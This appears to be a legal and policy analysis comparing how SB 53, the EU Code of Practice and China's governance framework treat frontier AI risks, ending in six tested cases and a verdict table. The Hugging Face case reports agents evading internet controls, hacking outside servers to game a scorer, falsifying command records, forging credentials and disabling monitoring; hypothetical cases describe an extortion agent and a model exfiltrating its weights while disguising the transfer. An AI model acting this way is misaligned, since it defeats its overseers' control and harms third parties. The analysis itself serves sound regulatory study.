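Manipulation is a useful test of the EU's influence, because signatories of the Code must assess it but SB 53 does not require anyone to. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked this risk and had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI had already dropped the category in April 2025, although its recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

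OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, under the revised framework, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Ordinary political persuasion might well fail the last condition, since voters can change their minds again. But the harm from a model that could make almost anyone act against their own interests would surely be severe. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI is still responsible. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter.

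OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers manipulation again, most likely because of the Code. OpenAI's handling of the risk has changed less. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. It prefers to monitor how people use its models after release.

Monitoring is a reasonable choice for a harm that laboratories can't easily reproduce, but the Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks, and OpenAI's public document has none for harmful manipulation. The full framework that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may contain more. Developers can also test persuasion before release, as the experiments with debaters and canvassers showed, even if such tests can't predict an election result.

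Anthropic also added manipulation to its list between December 2025, when it announced its compliance framework, and 23 July 2026, ten days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The announcement mentioned cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, but manipulation appeared only later, on the company's transparency page. The addition makes more sense as a response to EU law than to SB 53, though the timing alone does not prove it.

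Google DeepMind added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. Meta, which refused to sign, left manipulation out of its July 2025 framework. This is consistent with the Code changing which harms companies list, but Meta had chosen its categories before the Code was final, and four companies are too few to show that it did. There is stronger evidence that companies now list manipulation than that any of them would delay a model because of it.

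### What Chinese developers commit to

Chinese companies have made general promises rather than setting common thresholds. On 26 July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and several partners released an AI Safety Commitments framework in Shanghai. It expanded a December 2024 set of commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The full text, published by ITHome, has seven commitments on safety teams, model testing, data, infrastructure, transparency, frontier research and international cooperation.

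Signatories commit to setting a "realistic" baseline for risk and testing models before releasing or updating them. For large models, the tests should focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on uses such as healthcare, finance and law. Under the frontier research commitment, which the drafters strengthened in 2025, signatories should assess and prevent misuse in high-risk settings. That commitment doesn't mention weapons, loss of control or TC260's ideological risks. None of the seven commitments requires a company to state at what point it would stop a release.

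The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI also published in July 2025, is much closer to the Western documents. It sets yellow and red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an outcome developers should treat as intolerable. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, a developer can deploy a model with routine precautions. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and in the red zone it should suspend development or deployment.

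The framework uses three factors together to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold: the environment in which people deploy it, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. This is more complete than a capability score alone, because the same model can be safer in a closed laboratory than on a public website.

The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas for its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception and scheming. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively. The researchers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for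 biological and chemical risks.

Those results are now old, particularly for cyber offence, where models have improved greatly. Version 1.5 of the report, from February 2026, has harder cyber scenarios and new tests of models persuading other models. It also examines how agents change for the worse as they add to their own memory and tools. Because the tests changed, a model could move from green to yellow between the two versions without having become more dangerous.

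The areas in the Shanghai framework, the most detailed Chinese one, are much closer to the Code's four specified risks than to TC260's long list, and they leave out ideological security, cultural diversity and job losses. One likely reason is that binding content rules already make developers test for political material, so a separate frontier framework doesn't need to repeat that testing. Another is that researchers in China, Europe and the United States use many of the same tests. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy follows neither list closely when setting its levels, because they depend on how far a model has advanced relative to others. Following the international list is therefore not yet a general rule for Chinese companies.

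### Common mistakes

To set a threshold, a company needs to name an ability, such as planning a complete attack on a protected network, and explain how that ability could lead to the harm the law defines. The simplest mistake is to copy the legal definition instead. A company might promise never to release a model that could "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but nobody can test a model for that directly, so its engineers wouldn't know when to act. The company should still check its threshold against the legal definition, since a threshold for "novel" weapons or "unique" help can leave out harms that the law covers.

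Companies can also end up tracking only the harms that existing tests measure. OpenAI notes that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and the higher CBRN tiers in its governance framework describe only biological and chemical threats. It is sensible to limit what it publishes this way, but SB 53 and the Code both cover nuclear and radiological weapons, so OpenAI still needs a way to assess them. It says it will continue research and work with national security bodies.

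xAI's August 2025 framework shows a different version of the problem. As one criterion for loss of control, it required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Honesty is relevant to control, but a model could pass this test and still ignore a stop command. A score is only useful as a threshold if the developer can explain how failing the test would lead to the harm, and what other routes to the harm the test misses.

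The last mistake is to use one number for very different harms. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed perplexity as a promising basis for shared capability thresholds, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

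Overall perplexity is a reasonable measure of general progress, but it can hide a large difference in one dangerous field. Suppose 1% of the test text is about virology, and a developer has removed virology from the training data. If the model's perplexity is 80 on the virology text and 8 on everything else, its overall perplexity is 8 × 10^0.01, or about 8.2. Another model with a perplexity of 8 throughout would have almost the same score, although it might give far better advice on viruses.

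OpenAI's proposal allows for this by keeping other evaluations, and its criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Developers could use perplexity in this way to decide when to run more detailed tests, much as the computing thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act determine which models the rules cover. They would still need separate tests for virology, cyberattacks and manipulation before deciding which safeguards a model needs.

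## Six cases tested under all three rules

The first case below is real and the other five are invented. Unless otherwise stated, the assumptions are that the model is above the computing thresholds, that its developer is a large frontier developer and a signatory of the Code, and that some of the harm happens in the EU.

### What the EU requires before and after a harm

A signatory has to assess systemic risks in advance, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It also has to report serious incidents afterwards. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

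- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to make an incident serious, so many serious incidents have nothing to do with systemic risk. An escaped model that has hurt nobody, however, may pose a grave systemic risk without causing any of the four listed harms. The Code partly fills this gap, because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches (Measure 9.3) also applies when a model copies its own weights to an outside location. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that the Act alone doesn't require it to report a breach that caused none of the four harms.

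### Case 1: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face. No human directed them. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

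Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The known damage was small. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests.

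The breach fits two of SB 53's routes to catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of control. OpenAI would have trouble claiming meaningful oversight, because it wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. But nobody was hurt, and nothing published suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

It is harder to say whether the tests posed a catastrophic risk, since a risk can exist even if the harm turns out to be small. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and agents with a different aim might have destroyed other companies' data. One of OpenAI's teams had also noticed forbidden internet access in late May, so a later escape is easier to call foreseeable. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents wanted a better test score, that some refused to take part, and that a billion-dollar loss was therefore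 a remote possibility.

**Critical safety incident.** Three of the four branches require an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so they don't apply, but the branch on deceiving the developer might. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had successfully falsified the record to show a different command from the one it had run. All of the falsification was on a small scale. The percentage is approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts.

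The agents falsified records to fool the scorer, but a scorer isn't obviously part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". According to OpenAI, agents also forged administrator credentials for one of its internal systems, which fits that phrase better. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, because this evaluation was designed to elicit attacks on practice targets, not deception of OpenAI. The deception must still demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which depends on the same disputed question of how remote a billion-dollar loss was.

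Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their evidence of falsified records 16 days later. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that it "seems far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois.

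Attorney General Rob Bonta has used older laws. He opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he sued on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

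The complaint also mentions an event that may fit SB 53's deception branch better. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The branch protects monitoring, and internal use isn't an evaluation. But the agents would still have to have used deception, and disabling monitoring or suppressing its alerts isn't always deceptive.

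Under the EU's Code, the breach is evidence of two specified systemic risks, cyber offence and loss of control. The Code's definition of loss of control includes losing the ability to direct a model reliably. OpenAI had lost that ability for at least 11 days, even if it could still stop the agents once it noticed them on 19 July.

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so the five-day deadline for an initial report would have fallen on 25 July. A lawyer could argue that the unreleased model was outside the rules, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes this argument much weaker, assuming OpenAI had already released that model in the EU.

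**China.** The breach fits two entries in version 3.0 of the framework, which TC260 published two months later. The first, on unexpected behaviour, includes a box about models that broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. The second covers autonomous cyberattacks. The framework has no legal effect on OpenAI, but a Chinese laboratory whose agents did the same would easily see that both entries apply.

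### Case 2: a toxin made with a model's help

An attacker without scientific training makes a toxin and releases it in a theatre, killing 30 people and seriously injuring 25. Published papers already described the toxin and its effects. The model put the production steps in order and worked out why the attacker's first two attempts had failed.

The most natural reading of SB 53 counts the dead and injured together, which gives 55 people. If doctors later classify five of the injuries as minor, the total falls to exactly 50, and the attack no longer meets the threshold of more than 50. SB 53 doesn't define a chemical or biological weapon, but the treaty against biological weapons expressly covers toxins, so a court would very probably accept that this toxin qualifies.

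The exclusion for public information covers the facts about the toxin in the published papers, but not the model's explanation of the failed attempts, which nobody had published. The remaining question is whether that explanation materially contributed to the deaths. It probably did if the attacker had been about to give up. The developer would have a better defence if the chat records showed that the attacker had already found the mistake and only asked the model to confirm it.

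If the attack meets the definition of a catastrophic risk, it is also a critical safety incident, because the risk has materialised. The developer may not learn that its model was involved until the police find the attacker's computer, and so may not have to report the incident before then.

Under the Code, the signatory should have assessed this danger before release, because CBRN is a specified systemic risk. The public papers affect the estimate of uplift but don't remove the danger from the assessment. The signatory must also report the deaths once it learns that its model was involved. The Governance Framework's entry on weapons misuse covers the case regardless of the number of victims.

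### Case 3: extortion of 400 hospitals

A debt-collection company gives an AI agent a revenue target and stops supervising it. Over four days, the agent uses one software flaw to lock the records of 400 hospitals and demands payment from each. Each hospital loses $3 million, for a total of $1.2 billion.

SB 53 covers this type of conduct, since it is both a cyberattack and extortion without meaningful supervision. It is less clear whether it counts as one incident or 400. If it is 400, each causes far less than $1 billion in damage and SB 53's definition doesn't apply.

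The best argument for 400 is that lawmakers removed the word "scheme" from the bill, and this campaign is a scheme in the ordinary sense. Each hospital also received its own demand and decided for itself whether to pay, and a prosecutor could charge each demand as a separate crime.

The operation could still count as a single incident. The statute refers to losses arising "from a single incident involving a frontier model", which puts the focus on what the model did rather than on the number of victims, and here one agent acted continuously through one flaw. In a loosely analogous insurance dispute over a deductible, *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a California appeals court accepted that hundreds of thefts of diesel fuel could be a single occurrence if they were part of one organised scheme. The analogy shows only that this reading is possible, because an insurance contract is a poor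 guide to a statute from which lawmakers deleted "scheme".

Counting the hospital intrusions as one incident seems slightly better on these facts. Counting them separately would be better if the agent had spent a year finding a different way into each hospital.

The result also depends on what makes up the $3 million. Suppose each hospital paid $2 million in ransom, spent $500,000 restoring its records and lost $500,000 in income from cancelled appointments. If the lost income isn't property, the total is 400 × $2.5 million, or exactly $1 billion, and the statute requires more than $1 billion. Then the developer might have to report only if a patient had died or been injured and the agent's conduct counted as a loss of control.

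The EU rules require none of this counting. The signatory must assess cyber offence in advance, and it might have to report the attack even if only one hospital were hit. The shortest deadline, two days, might apply because hospitals can count as critical infrastructure.

The Governance Framework's entry on autonomous cyberattacks covers the campaign. Each loss is equivalent to about 21 million yuan. If the hospitals were in China and all of that was direct economic loss, one such loss alone would reach the second-highest level in China's separate rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents.

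### Case 4: a covert campaign before an election

In the three weeks before a national election, a political consultant uses a model to run fake accounts that pose as local residents. The accounts hold private conversations with 400,000 voters, with each message adapted to the voter's fears. Nobody is injured and no property is lost.

SB 53 doesn't cover this, and the developer has nothing to report, because nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer.

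This case is close to a textbook example of harmful manipulation under the Code. The consultant has a plan, the population is large, the messages are personalised and the voters can't tell who is influencing them. Even if a signatory thinks 400,000 people isn't a "large" population in a country of 80 million, it has to assess what its model makes possible, and the same consultant could have run ten times as many conversations.

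It is less certain that the campaign would have to be reported, because someone must identify an obligation it broke that protects fundamental rights. The GDPR is a good candidate, since it gives special protection to data about political opinions and the consultant probably compiled such data without consent. The EU's rules on political advertising, in force since October 2025, require paid political advertisements to name their sponsor, but lawyers could disagree about whether private conversations count as advertisements and whether this requirement protects fundamental rights or mainly regulates a market.

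In China, the closest entries are cognitive warfare and illegal information that threatens ideological security, both of which are in version 3.0, according to OhmyNews. Which one fits depends on the campaign's target and message. A campaign aimed at a foreign election matches TC260's original examples of cognitive warfare.

### Case 5: a $50 billion fall in share prices

An investment firm's unsupervised AI agent misreads a data feed and publishes a false report that a large bank has failed. Other firms' trading programs react, and shares lose $50 billion in one afternoon.

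SB 53 excludes lost equity value (section 22757.16), so none of that loss counts. The incident also doesn't involve any of the kinds of conduct the law covers, because the agent's mistake wasn't theft or a cyberattack, and the agent hadn't evaded anyone's control.

The exclusion mentions only equity, so if the bank's bonds also lost $2 billion in value, someone could argue that the bond losses count. The counterargument is that bondholders still own the same bonds, and that lawmakers mentioned equity only to remove doubt. The answer would matter if the agent had evaded control before it published the report, because the bond losses could then qualify as catastrophic harm.

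The Code doesn't name market crashes among its specified risks, but the signatory has to consider threats to economic security. This crash would clearly have a significant impact on the market, but it probably fails the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. On 6 May 2010, trading programs much simpler than any language model helped erase nearly $1 trillion of American share value within minutes, most of which returned the same day. The crash might meet the requirement if the agent had invented a convincing story and impersonated the bank's executives, since older programs couldn't do that.

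After the crash, the signatory would have to decide whether it counted as "serious harm to property". The AI Act does not exclude equity, and European courts treat shares as property in other contexts. But a fall in price leaves investors with the same number of shares, so a signatory could reasonably decide that the crash did not count. A careful signatory would report it within the 15-day deadline anyway.

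The false report fits the Governance Framework's entry on hallucination, or its entry on agents' reasoning and planning if the mistake arose while the agent was carrying out a longer task. Version 1.0 had already listed finance among the fields where such errors could threaten economic stability.

### Case 6: a model that copies itself and waits

During training, a model copies its weights to a rented server outside its developer's network. For six weeks the copy does nothing that anyone notices.

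The model has evaded its developer's control, so whether it poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 depends on how capable it is. It may pose one if it can break into well-protected networks without help, but not if it can barely complete a programming exercise.

A lawyer might also argue that the escape has already caused the loss. Property includes intangible property, and a model that cost $3 billion to build is worth much less to its developer if competitors can obtain it. But the developer still has the model, and nobody else is using the copy while it sits unnoticed on a server. The argument would be stronger if the copy appeared on a public website.

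The developer has to report the escape only if the model deceived it. If the model disguised the transfer as routine network traffic to avoid the developer's monitoring, the developer probably has to report it, provided that the model is dangerous enough for the escape to show materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model used an unmonitored connection, there may have been no deception and so no duty to report, even though the copy is equally dangerous.

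Under the Code, a signatory must assess loss of control in advance and report the escape within five days of learning about it. A provider that hasn't signed can reasonably argue that it need not report, because none of the harms in Article 3(49) has occurred.

China's framework covers the escape even if it causes no damage. The escape fits the entry on unexpected behaviour and the derivative risks, since the framework recognises that AI could replicate itself, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

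### The verdicts

Each verdict is followed by the clause that decides it and a confidence level. "High" means the wording leaves little room for argument, and "low" means a court or regulator could easily decide the other way. References such as (c)(1) are to section 22757.11 of SB 53.

| Case | SB 53: catastrophic risk? | SB 53: must the developer report? | EU: must a signatory assess it? | EU: must a signatory report it? | Governance Framework 3.0 |
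|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hugging Face breach | Actual harm too small: (c)(1), high. Risk arguable: "foreseeable and material", low | Probably not: (d)(4), low | Yes: cyber offence and loss of control, high | Yes: Measure 9.3, cybersecurity breach, medium | Listed: 2.1.1(d) and 2.2.3(c), high |
| 2. Toxin | Probably: "more than 50 people", medium | Probably: (d)(2), medium | Yes: CBRN, high | Yes: Article 3(49), death, high | Listed: weapons misuse, high |
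| 3. Hospital extortion | Slightly more likely than not: "single incident", low | Same answer unless someone is hurt: (d)(2), low | Yes: cyber offence, high | Yes: Measure 9.3, cybersecurity breach, high | Listed: 2.2.3(c), high |
| 4. Election campaign | No: (c)(1), no casualties or property loss, high | No: (d), high | Yes: harmful manipulation, high | Probably: Article 3(49), fundamental rights, medium | Listed: cognitive warfare or ideological security, medium |
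| 5. Share prices | No: section 22757.16, high | No: (d), high | Must consider it, but probably not systemic: "specific to high-impact capabilities", medium | Unclear: Article 3(49), harm to property, low | Listed: 2.1.1(a) or 2.2.1(b), medium |
| 6. Self-copying model | Only if the model is dangerous enough: (c)(1)(C), medium | Only if it also deceived the developer: (d)(4), medium | Yes: loss of control, high | Yes: Measure 9.3, copying of weights, high | Listed: 2.1.1(d) and derivative risks, high |
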